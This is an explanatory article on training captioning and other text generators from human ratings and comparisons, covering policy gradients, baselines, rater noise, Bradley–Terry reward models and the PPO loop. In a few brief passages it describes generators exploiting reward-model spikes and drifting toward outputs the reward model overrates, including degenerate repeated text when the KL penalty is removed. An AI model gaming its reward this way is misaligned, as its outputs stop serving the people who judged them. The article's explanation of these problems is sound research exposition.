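# Training captioning and other text-generating models from human ratings and preferences

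## How a text generator can learn from a score

An image captioning model describes pictures in ordinary language. It is one kind of sequence generator, a program that takes an input, such as an image, a sound clip or a sentence in another language, and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train such a model first on texts that people wrote. They can then train it on people's judgements of its outputs, so that it writes more of what people rate highly.

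Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now routine for language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that follows a model's initial pass over raw text as a central phase in building current systems. In captioning, researchers used automatic scores before they used human ratings. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained captioners to raise a score computed by a formula. In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) trained a captioner directly on human ratings, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

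### Learning by imitation

At each step a captioning model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of them all. The model draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole caption c for an image I is therefore a product, with one factor for each token w:

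p(c | I) = p(w₁ | I) × p(w₂ | I, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | I, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of "fruit on a market stall" is the product of the probability of starting with "fruit", the probability of "on" after "fruit", and so on. The model assigns some probability to every possible string this way. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over outputs is called the model's policy.

Likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the log-probability of captions that people wrote. Rennie's team did this on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, using 113,287 training images with five human captions each and a vocabulary of 10,096 words. At each position in a caption, the update raises the logit of the word the person used and lowers the logits of all the others.

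This works well enough that nearly every captioner starts from it, but, as Sharma and colleagues point out, it treats all reference captions as equally good, so a careless description influences the model as much as a careful one. The training data also contains no bad captions. A false caption loses probability only because probabilities must add up to one, and a good paraphrase that nobody wrote down loses probability for the same reason. Training also differs from use, a mismatch that Rennie and colleagues call exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from words that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, so errors can accumulate.

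### Formulas in place of raters

A score could supply what imitation lacks, and the easiest scores to obtain come from formulas that compare a caption with human references. BLEU, which was first used in machine translation, measures the share of a caption's n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words) that also occur in the references, and penalizes captions that are too short. CIDEr also compares n-grams but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, since a phrase that fits every picture carries little information about any one of them.

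Neither formula takes the image as an input, as Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) note in their survey, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*. Both also depend on the style and quality of the references. For example, raters gave "fruits and vegetables at a market stall" a perfect mark in the data that Sharma's team used. If that caption is the only reference, "fruit on a market stall" shares no run of four words with it, so the usual four-word version of BLEU, without smoothing, gives the second caption zero. Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigel* that such metrics track human judgement worst when a caption is correct but worded differently from the references.

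Measured agreement between these metrics and people is low. On one benchmark of expert judgements, the survey by Sarto and colleagues lists a rank correlation with people of 30.8 for BLEU and 43.9 for CIDEr, where 100 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Those captions are short, and agreement is worse on longer ones. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected over 6,000 human comparisons of detailed captions from 14 models and from human writers. The ranking of models by CIDEr correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.279), while the ranking by BLEU had a correlation of 0.424. On individual pairs, choosing the longer caption matched the human verdict 58.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for BLEU and 38.4% for CIDEr.

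A text generator can still learn from such a score. Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr and raised the best CIDEr result on COCO's evaluation server from 104.9 to 114.7. That gain doesn't show how much improvement a human reader would notice. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), by the server's organisers, had already adopted CIDEr-D, a variant meant to be harder to game.

### The expected rating and its gradient

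The more direct course is to make the human rating itself the thing that training raises. Write r(c | I) for the rating that people give caption c for image I. The aim is then to maximise the expected rating, the average over all captions the model might write, each weighted by its probability:

J = Σ p(c | I) r(c | I), summed over all captions c

(With many images, one averages J over them as well.) To improve J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. The ratings do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities have a derivative:

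∇J = Σ r(c | I) ∇p(c | I)

As it stands this sum is useless, because it runs over every possible caption. The way out is an identity from calculus, ∇log p = ∇p / p, or equivalently ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting it gives

∇J = Σ p(c | I) r(c | I) ∇log p(c | I)

which is an average over captions drawn from the model. And an average can be estimated from a sample: let the model write a few captions, get a rating for each, multiply each rating by that caption's ∇log p, and take the mean. Nobody has to differentiate the rating, which is fortunate, since a person's opinion has no derivative. This is the policy gradient, in the form that Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

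Likelihood training also follows ∇log p, but it uses captions that people wrote, all with weight one, whereas the policy gradient uses captions that the model wrote, each weighted by its rating.

If all ratings are positive, though, every sampled caption gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only the differences in size sort them out in the long run. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the rating and use r − b as the weight. Rennie and colleagues give the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient alone. The extra term is

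Σ p(c | I) b ∇log p(c | I) = b Σ ∇p(c | I) = b ∇ Σ p(c | I) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is, and the derivative of a constant is zero. The baseline may differ from image to image. It may not depend on which caption the model happened to draw, or b could no longer move outside the sum.

### Three captions for one image

Suppose that the model can write only three captions for a photograph of a fruit stall. Each begins with a different word, and that word fully determines the rest, so the logits of the three first words can serve as the logits of the captions. For a softmax over whole captions, the policy gradient on the logit of a caption with probability p and rating r simplifies to p × (r − J), where J is the expected rating.

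| Caption | Probability p | Rating r | p × r | r − J | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "fruit on a market stall" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.52 | +0.104 |
| B "types of fruit" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.12 | +0.036 |
| C "the best fruit in the world" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.28 | −0.140 |

The expected rating J is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.38. Adding these gradients to the logits once (a step size of 1) raises the probability of A to about 0.23 and B to about 0.32, lowers C to about 0.45, and raises J to about 0.41.

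C is the interesting one. It is the model's favourite and the raters' least favourite, and real captioners do produce this kind of thing: the likelihood-trained model in the study by Sharma and colleagues captioned one photograph "this is one of the most beautiful flowers in the world". A rating of 0.1 is direct evidence against such a caption, evidence that a set of human-written references cannot contain. Likelihood training on A and B as two references for this image would also get rid of C, but it would then settle at a probability of one half for each of the others and an expected rating of 0.7. The expected-rating objective keeps moving probability from B to A, up to a maximum of 0.9 with everything on A. (That is also a warning, since a model that maximises J completely has only one thing to say about each picture.)

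In practice, training estimates these gradients from sampled captions, which is why the baseline matters. If the model draws C and there is no baseline, the estimate for C's logit is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05, so the update makes the worst caption more likely. With a baseline of 0.38, the estimate is −0.28 × 0.5 = −0.14, so the update makes C less likely. Averaged over many draws, both versions give the gradients in the table, but the baseline reduces the variance of the single-draw estimates, summed over the three logits, from about 0.19 to 0.04.

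Nobody knows J exactly during training, so practitioners use substitutes. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two. One is a moving average of all past rewards, and the other is, for each sampled text, the mean reward of the other texts sampled for the same input. Rennie and colleagues used the score of the caption that the model writes when it always takes the most probable word. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), the reward depended on whether a second model could pick out the right image from the caption. A captioner trained without a baseline reached only 34.3% accuracy with 100 candidate images, which the researchers called poor, and they used a running mean in their main experiments. How much variance hurts probably depends on the model's starting point. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model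 already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes erratic updates much less likely than older work on weakly trained models suggested.

### Whose outputs, and when people judge them

The derivation assumed that captions are sampled from the current model. Training on such captions is called on-policy. Training is off-policy when the captions come from any other source, such as an older copy of the model, a different model, or a human writer. By this definition, which Zhao and colleagues use, ordinary likelihood training is off-policy.

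When the human judgements arrive is a separate choice. In online training, people judge new outputs while the model is learning. In offline training, all the judgements exist before it starts and no more come in; *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reserves the word for learning entirely from a fixed dataset. The two choices combine freely:

| | Online: people judge during training | Offline: people judged beforehand |
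|---|---|---|
| On-policy: captions from the current model | Raters score each new caption | A reward model, fitted to earlier ratings, scores each new caption |
| Off-policy: captions from another source | Raters score captions from an older copy of the model, and the current one trains on them | The model trains on stored captions with their stored ratings |

The literature uses the term "online" loosely. Ahmadian and colleagues, for instance, call a reward model's scores online feedback because the texts being scored are newly generated, although the human judgements behind the scores were collected earlier.

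The source of the training outputs matters because the gradient on a caption's logit includes the caption's probability, p, as a factor. If the fruit-stall image had a fourth caption with a perfect rating of 1 and a probability of 0.001, its gradient would be about 0.0006, and an on-policy sampler would draw it about once in a thousand tries. On-policy training is good at correcting captions the model already writes, such as C. Off-policy data can include a good caption that the model would almost never generate.

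### One score for a whole text

A rater who scores the caption "the best fruit in the world" 0.1 provides only that number, without marking the faulty words, supplying a better caption or rating an alternative such as "types of fruit". Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, call this the "bandit" setting, in which the system produces one output and receives a score for it, but no correct answer and no feedback on any alternative. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where a player who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes language models in the same terms, treating the whole response as a single action that earns a single reward.

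The same weight, r − b, applies to every token in a caption, because the caption's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Drawing C therefore lowers the probability of "fruit", which was right, along with "best" and "in the world", which were not. Training singles out the wrong words only over many captions, some of which contain "fruit" and score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that algorithms apply a single weight to all tokens unless they train another model to estimate the value of each partial text.

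The other consequence is that almost no possible output has a human rating, which is the central difficulty in this subject. For a twenty-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues count about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs. Captions have since become longer, averaging 257 tokens before training and 412 after it in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026). With a vocabulary of about 100,000, typical of current models, 257 tokens allow some 10¹²⁸⁵ strings. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no trained model would write, so the count exaggerates the problem, but ratings are still scarce. Sharma and colleagues had about 130,000 rated captions to train on, an average of 4.5 per image. Annotators for Cheng and colleagues needed 142 seconds per comparison, or more than 250 hours for 6,522 judgements.

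Computing the policy gradient requires a rating for each caption the model samples. If people had rated only A and C, the three samples in ten that produce B would have no rating. Each update also changes the model's distribution, so the captions it writes become less like the ones people rated earlier. If raters aren't available throughout training, developers can fit a reward model to the existing ratings and use it to score the other captions, or they can train only on the rated captions and use importance weights to correct for their having come from a different distribution.

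## Ratings or comparisons: asking people and fitting a reward to their answers

Before developers can fit a reward model or train on judged captions, they have to decide whether to ask people to rate how good one output is or to choose the better of two outputs for the same input. Most developers of language models now collect comparisons, but the captioning work described so far used ratings, and the most thorough experiment on the choice, in translation, slightly favoured ratings.

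### A yes-or-no question about a caption

Sharma and colleagues trained on ratings from a dataset called Caption-Quality, which Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues built for *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (2019). Volunteers on Google's crowdsourcing platform saw a photograph with a machine-written caption and were asked, "Is this a good caption for the image?" They could answer yes or no, or skip it. Ten people judged each caption. Levinboim's team dropped captions that more than two people had skipped and averaged the remaining answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They then rounded each average to the nearest eighth, so seven yeses out of ten answers become 0.75, and there are nine possible scores from 0 to 1.

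The public release has 58,354 training captions by 11 captioning models, fewer than the roughly 130,000 that Sharma's team trained on. It includes about 600,000 individual answers in all.

The question leaves "good" undefined on purpose. Separate scores for correctness, informativeness and fluency require trained raters and a decision about how to combine the scores. A single loose question avoids both requirements, but volunteers will apply their own tastes. For one photograph, "the yacht is a great place to take a rest" scored 0.875, while "this is a picture of a yacht" scored only 0.75.

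To check that the answers still reflected something useful, Levinboim's team had professional raters judge whether captions for 2,700 other images were correct and would help a person who cannot see the picture. A model fitted to the volunteers' answers was fairly good at finding captions that passed both tests. With the threshold set so that 80% of the captions it accepted were good, it accepted 71% of all the good ones. A model trained only to match images with their captions, without ratings, accepted 21% of them.

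A score based on ten answers still depends a good deal on chance. The team showed 509 captions to two different groups of ten raters, four weeks apart. The average difference was 0.015, so the standard had not drifted, and 85% of the paired scores were within 0.25 of each other. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.212, about what chance alone would produce. If half of all volunteers would approve of a caption, the scores from two random groups of ten would differ with a standard deviation of 0.22. A single score is therefore uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. In one case, two captioners produced the same caption, "people walking along the beach", for the same photograph, and one copy scored 0.25 while the other scored 0.5.

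### Strict raters, lenient raters and agreement

People's rating habits affect their answers to a yes-or-no question less than their scores on a five-point scale, where some people almost never give a 5. When experts scored aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

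Standardising removes much of this. From each score, subtract that rater's mean, then divide by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose that a strict and a lenient rater score the three fruit-stall captions from the previous section:

| Caption | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Strict, standardised | Lenient, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "fruit on a market stall" | 3 | 5 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
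| B "types of fruit" | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C "the best fruit in the world" | 1 | 3 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

If a strict rater gives captions A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1, and a lenient rater gives them 5, 4 and 3, the two agree on the order of the captions and the gaps between them, but give every caption a different score. Their mean scores are 2 and 4, and the standard deviation is 0.82 for both. If a dataset kept only the strict rater's score for A and the lenient rater's score for C, both captions would score 3. Standardising each rater's scores first, by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, would put A about 2.4 above C.

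The method assumes that all raters saw captions of about the same quality. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get bad captions will look strict. The method also needs enough scores from each person to estimate a mean, so it doesn't work for people who leave only one rating.

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how far raters agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores that different people gave the same item. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two scores for the same item are, on average, no closer than two scores picked at random. In the table, the raw scores for each caption differ by 2, so Dₒ is 4. Dₑ is also 4, so alpha is 0. Standardising the scores raises alpha to 1.

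Measured values of alpha fall between these extremes and are often low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people labelled texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

A low alpha means that individual raters are unreliable, but the average of several raters is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of the average of k raters as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α), where reliability is the expected correlation with the average of another k raters. With an alpha of 0.25, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.77.

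### How much noise training can stand

Nguyen and colleagues simulated several flaws in human ratings to see which ones matter. They used per-sentence BLEU scores in place of a careful expert's ratings, distorted the scores to imitate human raters, and trained translation models on them. With undistorted scores, one pass of training raised average per-sentence BLEU by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English.

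Coarse scores did little harm. Rounding scores to six or more levels did not reduce the gain, and rounding them to 0 or 1 still left a gain of at least a point. Uniformly harsh or generous scoring preserved at least 90% of the gain in most settings, although the harshest setting reduced the gain by up to 35%.

Random variation between raters reduced the gain most. The researchers modelled it on crowd workers' judgements of 7,200 translations, in which one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. Noise of that size cut the gain by about 30%. Noise with a fifth of that variance did not reduce the gain, and averaging the ratings of five independent raters lowers the variance by that much.

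If captioning resembles translation in this respect, Caption-Quality's nine levels and ten raters are ample. But the simulation drew each error independently, and adding volunteers won't help if most of them mistake the same fluent but false caption for a correct one.

### Two ways to fit a reward

Developers usually fit a reward model to ratings by minimising the mean squared error, the average of (r − r̂)² over all rated outputs, where r is the human rating and r̂ is the model's prediction. If people gave a caption 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, the squared error for that caption is 0.04.

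The model that Levinboim's team fitted this way took representations of the image, the caption and the detected objects from existing networks and learned how to combine them. On test captions its squared error was 0.053, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores. The same network had a correlation of 0.25 before it learned from any ratings. Some of the remaining error is out of any model's reach. The repeat test implies a noise variance of about 0.022 in each human score, so if the test captions divided raters as much as the repeated ones did, roughly two-fifths of the 0.053 is luck in who voted. (A similar model misled the captioner when Sharma and colleagues used it in training.)

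For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a reward and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and the update raises r(A) and lowers r(B) with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the update lowers r(A) and raises r(B) with a gradient of size 0.73, so the less expected answer changes the rewards more.

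Adding ten to both rewards, making them 11.2 and 10.2, still gives a probability of 0.73, so comparisons can determine only the difference between two rewards. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because people then don't have to give consistent absolute ratings.

However, when people compare only captions of the same image, the reward can add a different arbitrary constant to each image's scores. One photograph's captions might all score around 5 and another's around −3, with no loss in accuracy on any comparison. A baseline computed separately for each image cancels the constant, but with a single moving average over all images, training would make every caption of the first photograph more likely and every caption of the second less likely. A developer also cannot use such a reward to decide whether a caption is good enough to show anyone,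 which was the purpose of the model that Levinboim's team built.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two outputs being compared to share a prompt. *SoliReward* (2025), on rewards for video generation, uses this to turn good-or-bad labels on single videos into comparisons between videos with different prompts.

### Ties, and pairs in which both are bad

The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for "no preference", and many teams leave out pairs that receive that answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) discarded every pair that the annotator had marked "equal". For its chat-response dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) required annotators to choose one response, so that they could not stay neutral, unless neither response was valid. The team excluded those "neither" answers, along with the 10% of tasks on which annotators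 differed too widely and the 22% of samples in which their answers averaged out to no preference.

Leaving out ties loses information, because a tie is evidence that two rewards should be close. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a simple fix that counts a tie as half a vote for each side. The loss for that pair is then smallest when the two rewards are equal.

A fuller repair adds ties to the model as a third outcome. The probability that A wins becomes e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + k e^r(B)), with k greater than 1. The probability that B wins has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With k = 5, the value in *Reward Lightning* (2026), two outputs with equal rewards tie two times in three. That study and *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) both report that the plain model often gives tied videos clearly different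 rewards, whereas the version with ties keeps their rewards close. *SoliReward* raises the concern that training on wins and losses alone can leave spikes in the reward, which a generator then learns to exploit.

However ties are handled, comparisons don't show how good the captions are in absolute terms. Two excellent captions get the same label as two useless ones. If a captioner produces "the best fruit in the world" and "the best fruit in the country", a rater forced to choose has to pick one as better, while a rater using a scale would give both low scores.

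### Sixteen students, fourteen students and 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) is the fullest test of both ratings and comparisons, from the question to the trained model. It used German TED talks translated into English. Two translation models, one general and one adapted to the talks, produced 400 pairs of translations, chosen so that the two in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or marked "no preference". The students saw no reference translations, and a quarter of the items appeared twice to measure each student's consistency.

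| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.231, or 0.282 after standardising | 0.239 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves (mean alpha) | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Reward model's rank correlation with translation error | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| The same, with simulated judgements | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| BLEU after training on the reward model | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| The same, with simulated judgements | 28.2 | 27.8 |

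Students who rated translations agreed with each other about as much as students who compared them. Standardising the ratings to correct for personal habits then raised agreement among the raters, a correction that isn't available for comparisons. The students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They also found the task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating.

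Dropping inconsistent raters improved agreement more for ratings than for comparisons. The eight most consistent students had an alpha of 0.506 on standardised ratings, compared with 0.391 for the five most consistent on comparisons. Dropping the most disputed items instead, while keeping at least 70% of all items, gave comparisons the higher alpha, 0.352 compared with 0.324 for ratings. The comparison task had more items that were hard to judge, such as pairs of similar translations with different mistakes.

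The researchers then fitted a reward model to each kind of judgement, using squared error for ratings and a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. They checked the predictions against translation edit rate, the share of a translation that someone would have to change to match the reference. A good reward model's predictions should correlate strongly and negatively with this rate. Both correlations were weak, but the ratings model's was stronger.

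The last step was to improve the general translation model, which started at a BLEU of 27.0 on the talks. Training directly on the 800 logged translations and their ratings raised BLEU to 27.5. Sampling new translations and scoring them with a reward model raised it to 27.8 when the reward model was comparison-based and 28.1 when it was rating-based. By comparison, ordinary training on the talks' reference translations raised BLEU by up to 7 points.

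Ratings did better at every stage after collection, but several features of the experiment weaken this result. The rating-based model learned from 800 items and the comparison-based model from 400 pairs. Both also trained on 90,000 auxiliary translations with simulated scores computed from BLEU, which supplied four out of five training batches. No run used the auxiliary data alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' feedback.

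The comparison-based model may have had a further handicap. In the table's simulated rows, where the judgements contain no human noise, it did no better than it had with the students' answers. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the way they simulated preferences was the cause. They put the two BLEU scores, each between 0 and 1, into the Bradley–Terry formula, so a translation with a score of 0.6 beat one with 0.3 only 57% of the time. If the auxiliary pairs were labelled the same way, most of the comparison-based model's training labels were close to random. The experiment shows that a small set of careful ratings can work, but it's weaker evidence that ratings are better than comparisons.

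### 148,000 stars from customers

A large set of ratings can be much less useful than a far smaller one. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and an invitation to rate the translation, but no instructions on what the stars meant.

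Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 titles again, their average scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). One title for bean seeds got 1 star from customers and 4.66 from the experts. The customers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the transaction. But the experts also barely agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement), and a list of keywords for a car charger is hard to grade.

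Training on the star ratings did not improve the model's BLEU score, which went from 28.38 to 28.19. The final score was the same when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. A second method, which also used a reward model fitted to the ratings, reached 28.41.

The team then ignored the scores and trained on the old system's translations as if they were references, which raised BLEU to about 34.5. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.35, not significantly better than the 34.16 from a random selection of the same size. The model was learning the vocabulary of product titles, with almost no benefit from the star ratings.

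Customers' queries and clicks, which nobody had meant as judgements, did better as a signal. When a Spanish-speaking customer types a query, eBay translates it into English to search, then translates the titles it finds back into Spanish. If the customer clicks on a title, the original query is a good guide to the words that belong in its translation. Someone who typed "candado" for a bicycle lock would rather see "candado" than "cerradura", another word for a lock. The researchers rewarded each word of a translation that matched the query. The share of matching words rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% after plain training on the logged translations. BLEU reached 34.52, only about 0.1 above plain training on the same log. The reward therefore taught the model to use the customers' own words, which was what eBay needed, but most of the gain in BLEU again came simply from training on product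 titles.

The students in the TED study didn't agree with one another much either, so low agreement between single raters can't explain why their ratings worked and the customers' failed. One difference is the number of raters per item. If all sixteen students scored every translation, the reliability of their average would be about 0.83 by the Spearman–Brown formula, even before standardising. The eBay titles had two ratings each on average, and two-thirds had only one. The other difference is that the students knew they were judging translations. Averaging ratings from more customers would have made the measurement more precise, but the customers may not have been rating translation quality.

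### Why comparisons became the habit

Despite the result with the students, comparison is now one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback for language models, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). One argument for it is that developers don't have to teach thousands of raters a common scale. They can also ask for a ranking and split it into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons. A long tradition in psychology also supports the idea that people compare more reliably than they grade. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which comparison made teachers' marking of essays more consistent.

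Comparisons also capture differences too small to show on a rating scale. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two chat responses from 1 to 5 and then compare them. In 45.5% of the cases where the helpfulness ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. This matters more as models improve, because two outputs from a good model will often both deserve a 4.

Recent evidence on images and video mostly favours comparisons over ratings. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, the same annotators scored and compared videos, and the Bradley–Terry reward model was more accurate than the squared-error one at every dataset size. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed more closely with the group's ranking when making comparisons (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when giving ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

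For language models, the gap between ratings and comparisons is smaller. Wang and colleagues fitted a rating-based reward model and a comparison-based Bradley–Terry model to judgements of the same responses, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The rating-based model scored 93.0 and the plain Bradley–Terry model 91.5. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the Bradley–Terry score to 92.7. Fitting the ratings first and then continuing with the weighted comparisons gave the highest score, 93.7.

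Whether ratings or comparisons work better can also depend on the form of the test. Bansal and colleagues found that people's ratings and their direct comparisons of the same two responses disagreed 58% of the time, counting "equal" as a possible answer. They then fitted reward models to judgements by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and used them to pick the best of several outputs. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the model fitted to comparisons had an 11.2-point advantage over unselected outputs, and the one fitted to ratings had a 5.3-point advantage. When people rated the results instead, the advantages were 4 points for the comparison model and 5 for the ratings model. RewardBench consists of comparisons, so the performance of models fitted to ratings is more impressive there.

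### What a win is worth

Comparisons show which caption people prefer but not how much better it is, however many comparisons people make. Suppose one captioner corrects a dangerous falsehood about one photograph and another improves the wording for two others. In comparisons, the second wins two to one. A developer who cares mostly about truth would want the first captioner and a developer who cares mostly about style would want the second, yet both could give the same answer to every comparison. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that sees only those answers can satisfy both developers.

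The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how often people choose one output over the other, not from how much better they think it is. People will choose a text without a typo over the same text with one almost every time, just as they will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model can give the two pairs similar reward differences.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Labellers reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In a small test where people could also state which of two whole models they preferred, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In full training, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally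 often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by the amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the gain was in the cases that people cared about. The money was hypothetical, which is a known weakness of such questions. Five-point ratings don't reliably measure the strength of a preference, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth the same as the step from 4 to 5.

### Choosing the question

Ratings are useful when a developer needs to know whether an output is good enough, for instance to decide whether to show a caption. They are also the only option when each user sees a single output, as on eBay. They work best when several people judge each output and when a limited group of people each judge many outputs, so that their ratings can be standardised. Using more than about six points on the rating scale probably adds little.

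Comparisons work well when outputs are close in quality, as most pairs from a strong captioner are, and when many raters each contribute a few answers. Raters should be able to record a tie and, as a separate option, that both outputs are bad. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tested vision-language models as judges of video, similarly favours comparisons for choosing between close candidates and single scores for a calibrated signal.

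A reward doesn't have to take the same form as the question people were asked. *Think Before You Score* (2026) uses comparisons to help train a reward model for image generation, but the finished model scores each output separately. Scoring 16 outputs for one prompt then takes 16 evaluations, whereas judging every pair would take 120.

Asking for both ratings and comparisons is a sensible default if the budget allows. Annotators who have just rated two captions have already done most of the reading needed to compare them, and ratings show how good each caption is, which comparisons don't. Collecting both is better than deriving one from the other. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, comparisons computed from the differences between ratings made poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. A trial on a few hundred outputs, each judged twice by different people, will show whether the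 question measures anything before a company collects many thousands of answers.

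## Training on new outputs scored by a reward model

A reward model can score new captions immediately, so developers can train on them without keeping raters available. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human judgements for a task, then generated two million texts in each training run. But the judgements cover only a small part of what the model will write, and training tends to push it towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

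### The training loop

The developer starts from a likelihood-trained captioner and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model. The reward model stays frozen too. Training then repeats five steps:

1. The current captioner writes one or more captions for each image in a batch, drawing each word at random from its own probabilities.
2. The reward model gives each caption a score, r.
3. The program subtracts a cost for drifting from the reference model, β × log(p / p₀), where p is the caption's probability under the current captioner and p₀ its probability under the reference model.
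4. The program subtracts a baseline. The result is the caption's advantage.
5. An update raises the probability of captions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

The average of log(p / p₀) over the captioner's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and is measured in nats. The penalty in step 3 is therefore called a KL penalty, and β sets its weight.

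The penalty keeps the captioner's outputs similar to the text that people judged to train the reward model. It also discourages the captioner from putting all its probability on one output. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded cheerful text, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Three baselines

The three common methods use different substitutes for the expected reward as a baseline.

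Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the input and the words written so far. Changes in this prediction can show which word lowered the expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In the fruit-stall example, a perfect value function would predict 0.38 before the first word. If the captioner then writes "the", which commits it to "the best fruit in the world", the prediction falls to 0.1. The word "the" gets an advantage of −0.28, and the words after it get 0 because they don't change the outcome.

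A value function has to learn its predictions, so they are unreliable at first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) kept its parameters separate from those of the policy, the network that generates text, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. The value function, reward model and policy were all the same size, so with the reference model the method needed four large networks.

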